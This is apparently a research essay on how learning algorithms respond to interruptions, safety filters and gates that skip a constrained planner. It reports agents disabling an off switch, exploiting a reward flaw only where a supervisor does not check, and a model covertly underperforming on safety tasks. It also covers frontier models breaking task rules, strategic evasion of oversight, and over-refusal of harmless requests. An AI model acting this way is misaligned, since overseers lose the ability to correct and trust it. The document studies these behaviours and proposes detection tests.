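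A learner is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't stop it from learning to act optimally on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and ordinary Sarsa lacks it. In a two-state example from the proof, alternating between the states is worth 2 points without interruptions. If interruptions happen at least half the time in the second state, alternating is worth at most 1.75. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8 and never leads to an interruption, so Sarsa stays there. A small change to Sarsa, essentially the one that defines Virtual Sarsa, removes the problem.

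Their proofs allow the probability of an interruption to approach 1, but not too quickly, because the learner still has to explore. They also assume that the designer has written a correct reward. Langlois and Everitt extended the result for Q-learning to overrides that depend on the policy itself, such as those triggered by an uncertainty gate.

### A supervisor that checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small environment where the agent can exploit a flaw in the reward. The agent first chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. It then picks one of three actions.

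| Task | Complete it | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| In simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| For real | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. No planner is involved, but as in a constrained takeover, the agent loses reward because something else has chosen a lower-reward action.

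Each algorithm had 100 training runs of 10 million steps, and all runs of the same algorithm ended with the same choices. The expected returns below include the 10% chance of getting the other task.

| Policy | Task chosen | Supervisor steps in | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | 90% of episodes | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | 10% of episodes | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
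| Evolution strategy | Real | Never | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
| Always completing the task honestly | Real | Never | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa learned to exploit the flaw in either task. They started with the honest policy because of how the software broke ties, and training then lowered their return. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing the real task and kept being overridden. Empirical Sarsa switched to the simulation, where nobody overrides the agent. The honest policy would have tripled Empirical Sarsa's return, but its update rule treats the takeover as a fixed feature of the real task, so it can't learn that behaving differently in the simulation would prevent the takeover.

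The evolution strategy needed far more training, and it found a policy that exploited the flaw only where the supervisor didn't check and otherwise behaved well.

Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, despite their very poor returns, because their constant failures alert the supervisor to the flaw in the reward. Someone who looked only at the number of takeovers would rate the evolution strategy as equal to the honest policy.

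### The off switch and the whisky

A learner that ignores takeovers also ignores other things that change its actions, including damage to itself. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small grid environments that show this. In both, the agent loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

In the off-switch environment, the way to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being stopped until the episode ends. A button disables this interruption but takes extra steps to reach. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone. In the whisky environment, the agent gets 5 extra points for drinking a flask of whisky on its way to the goal. After that, 90% of its moves are random and it struggles to reach the goal, so it should walk round the flask.

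Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both.

| Learning rule | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

None of the algorithms handles both the interruption and the whisky correctly, because both replace the agent's chosen action with another one, and each algorithm either accounts for such replacements or doesn't. (Some Virtual Sarsa runs wavered between strategies in the off-switch task, probably because of unstable training.) A delivery robot that learned to ignore its planner's takeovers in this way might also fail to learn that driving through deep puddles ruins its steering.

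An engineer can get around this by recording the action the planner executed for takeovers and the action the policy proposed for steering faults. Q-learning ignores a change to the action if the training data contain the executed action. If they contain the proposed action, Q-learning treats the change as part of the environment and learns from its consequences. Langlois and Everitt note that recording proposed actions works only if the change depends on what the policy does in the current state, not on the rest of the policy.

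This choice is easy to get wrong. Leike and colleagues had to change their code to record the executed action before Rainbow, an elaborate version of Q-learning, ignored the off switch.

To tell whether a method ignores takeovers, an engineer has to look at its update rule, particularly which next action the rule uses. The earlier explanation was that algorithms differ by whether they learn about the policy they are currently following (on-policy) or can learn about a different one (off-policy), but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores takeovers.

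### Where policy gradients stand

Much current training uses policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO, which is common in robotics, and the GRPO method for language models. In their simplest form, they change the policy's weights θ in proportion to

G·∇ log π(b | s)

where b is the action that the policy proposed and G is the return that followed, takeovers included. If proposing to cross at the north entrance leads to the planner's detour, G is low and the proposal becomes less likely. The earlier turn towards the north entrance becomes less likely too. Policy gradients should therefore account for takeovers both now and later.

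The early evidence is mostly consistent with this. Orseau and Armstrong left it open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues later trained an agent with A2C, a policy-gradient method, in the off-switch environment, and it learned to press the button that disables the switch.

Langlois and Everitt also tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, and its result fits less neatly with the others. They used an artificial task with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, in which the system is more likely to execute an action the less the policy favours it. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average, while Q-learning favoured the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE earned −0.54, less than either, and Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to future work.

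A likely reason is that the usual policy gradient formula assumes the override doesn't depend on the policy's weights. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) derives a policy gradient with a safety filter in the loop and states this assumption. If a gate depends on the policy's uncertainty, the true gradient also contains the feedback term that causes signal suppression. Ordinary PPO leaves this term out.

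Research since 2021 has mostly dealt with safety filters, which correct single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. A designer can treat such a filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy. The paper proves that both treatments give identical updates at every step for A2C, so switching between them won't make A2C ignore the filter. The proof doesn't cover PPO.

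*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO. It updates the policy with the probability of the proposed action and the return after filtering, and presents the resulting adaptation to interventions as an advantage. On a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk while staying clear of a protected region, the method reached a 99.95% safety rate and kept 97% of the return the robot earned without a filter.

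Recording the executed action makes Q-learning ignore takeovers, but on-policy algorithms can't readily do this. According to *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), they have to store the proposed action, while off-policy algorithms can store either one.

PPO probably has the full adversarial state incentive but only part of the adversarial policy incentive. It learns to avoid proposals that set off the gate, but its gradient doesn't directly push the uncertainty signal down. A language model that writes its own mode token is more exposed, because the decision to call the planner is one of the trained actions. These conclusions are inferred from the update rules. The results in *FAITH* don't test them, because its filter reads the state and the proposed action but not the policy's uncertainty.

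Off-policy methods that train a policy (the actor) alongside a value estimate (the critic) could behave like either Empirical Sarsa or Virtual Sarsa. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on executed actions. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a critic trained this way estimates the value of the policy and the filter together, so its estimates account for later interventions, as in Empirical Sarsa. If each update instead uses the actor's unfiltered next action, the method should behave more like Virtual Sarsa. This is also an inference, but it suggests that a small implementation choice could determine whether a robot learns to avoid its planner.

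### When it is safe to adapt

Robotics researchers generally want the policy to adapt to its safety filter. A policy that does not account for the filter may keep attempting the same unsafe action and triggering the same correction, which makes the robot jerk back and forth.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows when this adaptation is harmless. It defines a perfect filter as one that changes an action if and only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. With such a filter in place during and after training, the policy that earns the most reward is also the best of all safe policies. In the paper's experiments, robots with a filter committed no violations during training and performed at least as well in the end as robots without one.

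The result holds because a perfect filter has no gaps to exploit. If the planner took over before every yard crossing, at either entrance, the robot would gain nothing by heading south. It would learn to take the road by itself, and the takeovers would stop, as the designer wants.

An uncertainty gate has gaps by design, since it leaves any confident policy in charge. The adversarial state incentive is dangerous to the extent that such gaps exist and lead to more reward. Even the filter in *FAITH* falls short of the ideal, because it is a trained network. Zhang and colleagues say that their own version of the theorem doesn't guarantee that the deployed robot is safe.

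### If the planner is later removed

Ignoring takeovers does not make a policy safe to deploy later without the planner. The Q-learning robot at the north entrance has never stopped trying to cross the yard, and without the planner it would cross on every delivery instead of one in ten. Safe interruptibility even requires this behavior when the reward leaves out accidents, because the learner must act as if it will never be interrupted again, and the short cut then earns the most reward.

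The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the algorithms that account for takeovers. In the three-state experiment, every algorithm learned to exploit the flaw in the real task, so none of them would behave as intended if the supervisor were removed. The robot trained with Empirical Sarsa already crosses the yard on every delivery with the planner switched on.

*Safety Filtering While Training* warns that policies trained with a filter can also come to depend on it. Part of the reason is that many unsafe proposals lead to the same corrected action and therefore the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues show that this can leave the learner with no signal to move its proposals back into the safe range. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) adds that some methods overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter has corrected their consequences.

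The algorithms do differ in what an engineer would see when deciding whether to remove the planner. The Q-learning robot triggers a takeover on 90% of its deliveries, a clear sign that it isn't ready to drive alone. The robot that heads for the south entrance triggers none, and its log looks the same as that of a robot that has learned to take the road.

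## What is lost when the planner is not called

Skipping the planner makes a system less safe only if the planner would have chosen a safer action than the reactive policy, and the number of planner calls doesn't show whether it would have.

### Harmless and harmful disuse

Skipping the constrained planner increases expected harm if the planner would have acted more safely than the reactive policy in the same situation. In the inequality for when a designer wants a call, H is the expected harm that the planner prevents, so H is positive in this case and zero if the policy already acts as safely as the planner would.

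A designer who counts all of the harm from not calling the planner would still skip a call that causes more loss than it prevents. Not calling the planner can therefore be harmful without being under-invocation.

The policy doesn't have to do exactly what the planner would do. A robot that takes a different legal road to the customer may be just as safe.

### Running the planner without following it

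To tell harmless from harmful disuse, an engineer can run the planner in situations where the gate declined to call it, without carrying out the plan. This is a comparison run, and it has five steps:

1. The system logs every situation in which the gate leaves the reactive policy in charge.
2. The engineer draws a random sample from the log.
3. For each sampled situation, the world model predicts what happens if the policy stays in control for the next T steps, and the planner's constraints score the predicted states.
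4. The planner searches for its own plan from the same situation, and the same constraints score that plan.
5. If the policy's predicted course breaks a constraint that the plan respects, the run counts as a rejection. Its severity is the difference in expected harm.

The average over n runs estimates how much harm each declined call lets through:

D = (1/n) Σᵢ max(0, h_policy(sᵢ) − h_planner(sᵢ))

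where h is the expected harm of a course of action that starts in situation sᵢ. Weighting by severity matters because rejections can be frequent and trivial or rare and serious. Here are three robots with invented numbers, except that the yard keeps its 2% chance of a 500-point accident.

| What the robot does | Declined calls with a rejection | Average severity | Expected harm per declined call |
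|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the road | 0% | – | 0 |
| Cuts corners over grass verges | 20% | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| Sometimes crosses the school yard | 1% | 10 points | 0.1 points |

The planner rejects the corner-cutting robot's course 20 times as often as the yard-crossing robot's, but the yard-crossing robot causes five times as much expected harm.

Comparison runs also reveal rare dangers much sooner than accidents do. If 1% of declined calls lead into the yard, 300 runs have about a 95% chance of including at least one crossing. An engineer who waited for somebody to get hurt would need about 15,000 declined calls for the same chance of seeing an accident, because only one crossing in 50 ends in one.

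The sample has to be random, because checking only situations with a fairly high uncertainty signal would leave out the yards that the policy crosses with confidence. The engineer should also keep the results out of the gate's reward, although the same runs can supply training labels.

### Three hard cases

A policy that has copied the planner may be unsafe on a new street even if it is safe on every street it trained on. Labiosa and Hanna's gate stopped calling the planner during joint training, which was harmless because the same tasks kept coming back. If the delivery robot moved to another city, it could begin to cross yards that look unlike those it trained on, and comparison runs on its old log would still show no rejections. Not calling the planner is therefore harmless only for a particular policy in a particular range of situations, so engineers have to keep making comparison runs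 after deployment.

A policy that stays on routes where the planner finds nothing to reject is harder to judge. If those routes are safe, the disuse is harmless, even if the policy learned them only because they keep the planner from taking over. But the planner may find nothing to reject because its constraints leave out a hazard, such as a lane where children wait for a bus. By the definition above, this is still harmless disuse, since the planner would have sent the robot down the same lane. The fault lies in the constraints, and comparison runs can't detect it. Training on reward can make this fault worse by steering the robot towards fast routes that no constraint covers.

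The planner's constraints can also be mistaken. Suppose the map still shows a school yard where the city has built a public street. Every comparison run there produces a rejection with a severity of 10 points, even though the robot does no harm by driving through. The test measures the harm the planner predicts, but the definition depends on actual harm, so people need to check some rejections against the real world.

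A correct constraint and a mistaken one can both lower the reward by three points, and training on reward alone does not teach a gate to treat them differently. Learning to skip the planner on that street therefore does not show that the gate detected the error in the map. The engineer should correct the map instead of relying on the gate to ignore it.

### Do policies learn the constraints?

Skipping the planner is more likely to be harmless if the reactive policy learned the planner's constraints during training. In 2021 and 2022, robotics and control researchers studied a version of this question by training policies alongside a safety backup that intervened when it predicted danger, then switching the backup off.

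*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-player version of Snake. Before each crossing, a program called a shield models the possible moves of both snakes over the next few steps, calculates the risk of a collision along each corridor, and blocks the corridors that are too risky. The shield is close to a constrained planner, but it only rules out moves and leaves the policy to choose among the rest.

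In one experiment, the reward encouraged the snake to win by cutting off its opponent, a risky tactic. Könighofer and colleagues then played 1,000 games with each trained policy, with and without the shield.

| How the policy trained | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, no feedback about blocked moves | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, −100 for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
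| Permissive shield, −100 for each blocked move | 741 | 925 |

The policies that trained with a shield and got no feedback about blocked moves failed to learn the safety constraints. The shield prevented collisions, so the snake never lost points for them, and a blocked move could look as good as any other. Penalising blocked moves helped, but policies trained this way still did worse without the shield than the policy that had never trained with one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the cause of a collision harder to learn because it applied to moves that might lead to a collision several steps later.

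With the shield on, all four policies won about equally often. An engineer who tested the system only that way would not have known that one policy depended on the shield far more than another.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022), the largest of these early studies, trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In engineering, run-time assurance means a monitor that overrides unsafe actions. The next table covers one such monitor, which runs a simulation to check whether its backup controller could still keep the system safe after the proposed action. The figures are averages over ten training runs with PPO.

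| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with the backup | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent if its return and success drop sharply without the backup. Dependence developed in some training runs and not in others with the same settings, apparently by chance. Penalising overrides made it less likely but didn't prevent it in two-dimensional docking. The penalty there was 0.001 points per step and a successful docking earned 1 point, so a policy that relied on the backup for 100 steps would lose only a tenth of the docking reward. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to later work.

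The policies that most consistently did well without a backup were trained without one. They lost points whenever they broke a safety rule, so they learned from their own violations, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a real setting such as a school yard.

These policies all learned from reward rather than by copying the backup's actions, so the results are only indirect evidence about distillation. Copying a constrained planner at least exposes a policy to the safe action, which blocking its move may not do.

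### Larger penalties and longer foresight

An algorithm from 2021 called SAILR came closer to passing the constraints on. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, wanted a policy that could work without its backup, because a backup that plans may take too much computation to run after training. SAILR compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of letting the backup act:

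A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ)

Here Q estimates the chance of ending up in an unsafe state, a is the proposed action and μ is the backup. If A exceeds a threshold, the backup takes over. In the training data, the run ends at that point with a penalty R, which is negative. The policy therefore gets no reward for what the backup does afterwards, which removes one incentive to rely on it.

Wagener and colleagues prove a limit on how unsafe the policy can be once the backup is gone:

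risk without the backup ≤ risk with the backup + ε/|R|

where ε is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in the training problem. If ε is 0.1, a penalty of 1 allows up to 10 percentage points of extra risk, and a penalty of 10 allows up to 1 point. In practice a very large penalty can also make training unstable, which may increase ε.

The experiments followed the same pattern. A simulated running robot called the half-cheetah earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. Larger penalties lowered its return and made it safer once Wagener and colleagues removed the backup. Here, learning the constraint meant giving up reward, as it does for the delivery robot that takes the road.

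How far ahead the backup looked also affected how safe the policies were without it. In the main experiment, a simple rule that checked only the next time step prevented every violation during training, but policies trained with it were consistently unsafe on their own. Policies trained with a planner that looked 16 steps ahead were consistently safe on their own. Any penalty above zero was enough with the planner, whereas the simple rule needed a fairly large one.

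This is probably because a short-sighted rule can step in too late. Suppose a policy earns 1 point by moving into a position where every action triggers a takeover, and the takeover subtracts half a point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5, so the policy learns to go there. Without the backup, the same move leads to harm. A backup that looks further ahead can step in while the policy still has a safe alternative, and the policy can then avoid the penalty by choosing it. For the delivery robot, this would mean taking over before it enters the yard.

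SAILR's results don't carry over directly to a gate that calls the planner based on uncertainty. In SAILR, the backup takes over when it predicts danger, so a policy that avoids takeovers mostly avoids danger too. Penalising calls from an uncertainty gate would only teach the policy to avoid disagreement among its networks, which it could do while still acting dangerously.

### A backup that is almost never needed

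The more recent *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) seems to include a case of harmless disuse. Its policy chooses both a control input and how long to wait before its next decision. A monitor predicts the next state, and if the prediction exceeds a safety limit, a standard controller takes over. Each override subtracts 100 points, far more than the policy can usually earn in a step.

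Policies trained with the SAC algorithm triggered no overrides in ordinary tests on a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simple drone. They therefore stayed within the monitor's limits by themselves, at least under those conditions.

A learned policy can stay within its constraints without imitating the backup controller. In one set of tests, the cart strayed about 24 times as far from its central position under the learned policy as under the backup, by the study's measure, yet it stayed within the limits. An engineer who compared only the two controllers' actions would have found large differences and might have concluded that not using the backup was harmful. Comparison runs should therefore count broken constraints rather than differences in action.

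Haroon and colleagues also tested the policies on a cart-pole system 30% lighter than in training. Overrides rose from almost none to 13.91% of steps, and every run finished safely. Training the policies on a range of masses removed this sensitivity with almost no loss of performance.

A planner should come back into use this way when its policy encounters something new. It worked here because the monitor checks a predicted state against a limit, regardless of the policy's confidence. An uncertainty gate would have called the planner only if the policy's networks disagreed about the lighter cart, and they might not have.

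### Does thinking make language models safer?

When a robot skips a planner that has guardrail costs, it chooses its action without them. It is less clear what a language model loses when it answers without thinking first. Comparing the two assumes that thinking leads the model to apply safety rules to its answer, and the evidence for this is mixed.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, gave 1,128 harmful requests to a range of reasoning models, including Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking made the answers riskier in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), safer in mid-sized ones, and riskier in the largest (235 billion). Gao and colleagues attribute the last result to a tendency to help with everything, which made harmful answers more usable. Only one model was that large, so its result may not be an effect of size.

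A benchmark of only harmful requests has another weakness, because a model can improve its score just by refusing more often. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, therefore used 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They tested four open models with roughly 7 to 20 billion parameters, and generated 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without.

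The majority decision to answer or refuse was the same whether or not the model thought first on 70% to 97% of the requests, depending on the model and the set. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both sets. Three models tended to answer more requests when they thought first, including harmful ones, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more, including harmless ones.

The decision also seems to form early. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

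They then cut the written reasoning short at various points and generated eight final answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the quantity

4q(1 − q)

is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20% of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2, roughly what a 95–5 split would give. The rest of the thinking rarely changed the outcome.

An early decision isn't necessarily bad, since many requests are obviously harmful or obviously fine. But the models often appeared to deliberate after the decision was settled. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards answering. About three quarters of these switches happened when at least 95% of the final answers already went the same way. The few switches with a measurable effect nearly always moved the answer in the direction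 the text suggested, so written deliberation can influence the outcome in rare cases.

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined reasoning models' responses to 2,000 prompts from a collection of harmful requests. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model identified the potential harm in its reasoning and then helped anyway. In more than half of these, it added a warning to its answer. In most of the others, it reinterpreted the request as harmless, for example by reasoning that the user might be a student.

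Mao and colleagues conclude that the later reasoning overrides a correct judgement. Ri and colleagues' findings suggest another explanation, that the model was going to answer from the start and the reasoning only supplied a justification. Mao and colleagues' analysis can't show which explanation is right, because every answer in it came with reasoning. It shows that noticing a danger isn't enough to prevent a harmful answer, but it doesn't show that the same models would do better without reasoning.

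### Training models to reason about safety rules

Most of these models may never have learned to use their thinking for safety. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, a method that tries to teach this by training a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers. A model that can apply a rule might handle requests unlike any in its training and distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. If the method works, the model applies its safety constraints while thinking, and a gate that skips the thinking removes a safeguard.

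Recent tests of similar methods on open models give only partial support. Ri and colleagues tried six training methods on their four models. One method, STAR-1, uses 1,000 examples of reasoning grounded in a written safety policy, so it resembles deliberative alignment on a small scale.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after STAR-1 | Harmless requests refused, before and after STAR-1 |
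|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |

The starting rates are high because Ri and colleagues chose difficult prompts. In three models, the training reduced harmful answers but increased needless refusals. In GPT-OSS-20B it did the reverse, perhaps because the new examples disrupted the model's existing safety training. None of the six methods improved both rates in any of the four models.

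STAR-1 looks much better in Mao and colleagues' tests, where it reduced Qwen3-8B's average rate of harmful answers from 41.7% to 16.2%, while the model's average score on mathematics, science and coding fell by less than two points. But those safety scores come only from harmful requests, so they don't measure the sharp rise in refusals of harmless ones that Ri and colleagues found in the same model.

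In Mao and colleagues' comparison, R2D, another method that trains models to reason about safety, reduced the rate of harmful answers to 13.5% but lowered the average reasoning score from 81.3 to 61.4. Mao and colleagues' own method keeps the reasoning steps that identify the danger, rewrites those that justify answering anyway, and trains the model on the result. It reduced the rate of harmful answers to 11.5% and lowered the reasoning score only to 79.9. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, and the reasoning score fell by less than one point. These results are impressive, but the same doubt about harmless requests applies.

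These experiments add a short round of training to fairly small existing models. A large developer can use deliberative alignment throughout a model's training, with far more examples and reinforcement learning, and that may work better. So I would not be surprised if thinking mattered more for safety in the largest current models, but we can't tell how much more from the results for small ones.

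### Constraints in a search and constraints in text

A planner with guardrail costs applies its constraints as part of the search. Suppose the search adds 5 points to the cost of any plan that enters the school yard. The road costs 9 and the short cut through the yard costs 6 + 5 = 11, so the planner picks the road whenever its world model correctly predicts where the robot will go. With a guardrail cost of 2 points, the short cut would cost 8 and the planner would pick it. In both cases, an engineer can tell from the costs what the constraint does and what is lost when the gate skips the planner.

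Written reasoning has no constraint term like the planner's. A model may mention a safety rule and then ignore it, or follow the rule without mentioning it. Skipping the reasoning may therefore make answers less safe in some models but not in others, so the effect has to be tested in each model.

An engineer can still make comparison runs on a language model by taking requests that it answered directly and generating new answers with thinking turned on. But unlike the output of a planner with reliable constraints, the new answers can't serve as the standard, because they may be less safe than the direct ones. An independent judge has to score both answers, and the sample has to include harmless requests. Ri and colleagues ran essentially this test when they compared the two modes. For three of their four models, a gate that learned to skip thinking would probably have led to fewer harmful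 answers but more refusals of harmless requests.

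## When avoidance becomes strategic evasion of oversight

A system can avoid its planner in all the ways described so far without representing that planner. Avoidance is strategic evasion only if the system avoids a check because it represents the check and what the check would prevent. The two kinds of avoidance can look the same from outside, since the planner runs less often in both cases.

### From trained bias to strategic evasion

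The delivery robot could end up crossing the school yard unchecked in four ways, which differ in how much the system has to contain.

The least demanding case is a biased gate. Training on reward has shifted the gate's weights so that it calls the planner less often near the yard. Its inputs are unchanged, and none of them needs to carry information about constraints.

Avoidance can instead be a habit that the reactive policy has learned. The robot heads for the south entrance, where its networks agree, because earlier runs that went that way earned more reward. The policy needs no information about the gate, and the robot would take the same route even if the planner were disconnected.

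With conditional avoidance, the policy behaves differently depending on whether the gate is active, so it needs a cue. Suppose the robot's camera can see a status light that glows whenever the planner is available. The robot takes the road when the light is on and crosses the yard when it is off. A rule with two entries is enough to produce this behavior, even though it looks cunning. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment learned something similar, exploiting the flaw in the reward only in the task that the supervisor didn't check.

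Evasion is strategic only if the system represents the takeover and the detour that would follow, and chooses its route to avoid them, rather than just reacting to a cue. It could then respond to a check it had never encountered in training.

An engineer could try to separate these cases with three experiments:

1. Put the gate from before training back and leave the policy alone.
2. Switch the status light on and off while the planner stays disconnected, so that any change of route comes from the cue and not from a takeover.
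3. Give the robot a new map that marks the south entrance as a place where the planner now takes over, and watch the first delivery, before any takeover has happened there.

| Cause of the missing calls | Old gate restored | Status light changed | New takeover map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased gate | Calls return | No effect | No effect |
| Quiet habit | Calls stay rare | No effect | No effect |
| Conditional avoidance | Calls stay rare | Route changes | No effect |
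| Strategic evasion by the policy | Calls stay rare | Route changes | Route changes at once |

The map experiment is the weakest of these because a policy trained on thousands of different takeover maps might respond to a new one out of habit. The line between conditional avoidance and strategic evasion is therefore blurry. A further test would remove the ban on the yard from the planner's rules and tell the robot about the change. The north entrance would then be the better choice even with a takeover, because the short cut there takes six minutes plus half a minute of computing, compared with seven minutes through the south. A robot that had been avoiding the planner to use the short cut should go north, while one acting on a learned reflex would probably keep heading south.

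A system capable of strategic evasion might also recognise when it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a system that can deceive and knows it is being evaluated could look benign in tests and act differently in use. Biased gates and learned habits don't pose this problem, which makes them much easier to study.

### Damage without intention

Crossing the yard is equally dangerous whatever caused the robot to skip its planner. A biased gate may do more damage than a strategic system, because engineers looking for deliberate evasion can miss it on every delivery for years.

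Language models provide a recent example of behavior that could slow safety research whether or not it is strategic. OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra on matched coding tasks framed either as safety research or as work on AI capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that the model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. An OpenAI researcher quoted there says the company has no evidence that this was strategic. The researcher's simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

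The cause of the avoidance matters for repairs. Suppose the engineer makes the planner take over at the south entrance as well. A robot that avoids the planner out of habit will still drive there, and the planner will send it round by road. Further training might eventually lead the robot to another gap, but a strategic system could look for one on its first delivery after the change.

### What else strategic evasion requires

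Strategic evasion requires three conditions beyond the five premises of the argument about trained gates: knowledge of the gate, a goal that the constraints obstruct, and the ability to plan.

To evade oversight strategically, a policy must know roughly when the gate calls the planner and what the planner would then prevent. Redwood Research's list of the abilities a model would need to evade an audit begins with noticing the test or the oversight. A robot's policy network may never receive this information. If the planner's takeovers affect its training, the network could still learn which places lead to low reward, but that is much less than knowing that a planner rejects certain routes there.

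Training on reward doesn't automatically give a system the kind of goal that strategic evasion requires. A robot that crosses the yard because crossing earned more last time has a habit. To have a goal, it would need to represent early delivery as an outcome and choose whatever actions lead to it, including ones that training never rewarded. The constraints must also get in the way of that goal, which they do only where the planner would give up some task reward to satisfy them.

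More capable models don't necessarily have more troublesome goals. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules to finish. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, each model broke them in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, with no clear link to capability. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model and doesn't take the behaviour as proof of intent to deceive.

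The ability to plan is the most puzzling of the extra premises. If the system plans only in the constrained planner, and the evasion is meant to keep that planner from running, it is unclear what plans the evasion.

### Planning inside a reactive network

A reactive network can learn to plan by itself. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no explicit world model, but it has some internal memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

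Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They looked for all of this inside the network:

1. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal state. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether and from which side the player would next step onto it, and which way the player would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes that saw only the board.
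2. They watched the predicted routes change as the network computed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles the network seemed to start with an obvious route, find it blocked and form a longer one. Its routes also became more accurate when the player had to stand still for five steps and the network had more time to compute.
3. They edited the internal state in puzzles with a short and a long solution. The edits marked squares on the short route as places the player would never step and pointed the player towards the long route.

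The network normally chose the short route. After edits to its last layer, the player took the long one in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for edits made with random probes. Similar edits to the route of a box worked in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1%. Changing the internal routes changed what the network did, so they weren't just a by-product of its choices.

This complicates the idea that a reactive policy acts without search. Training on reward produced something that closely resembles a search, though nobody had written one into the network. Guardrails don't constrain this kind of search because they sit in a separate module that the network doesn't use. A robot with a constrained planner that engineers can inspect could therefore also have an unconstrained one that they don't know about.

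The network planned only how to solve puzzles, and the experiment included no gate. To plan around a gate, a similar network would have to learn to predict takeovers. That seems possible if takeovers affect its reward in training, much as walls do in Sokoban, but Bush and colleagues didn't test anything like it. They found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, and they leave open whether generic networks learn to plan in generic environments.

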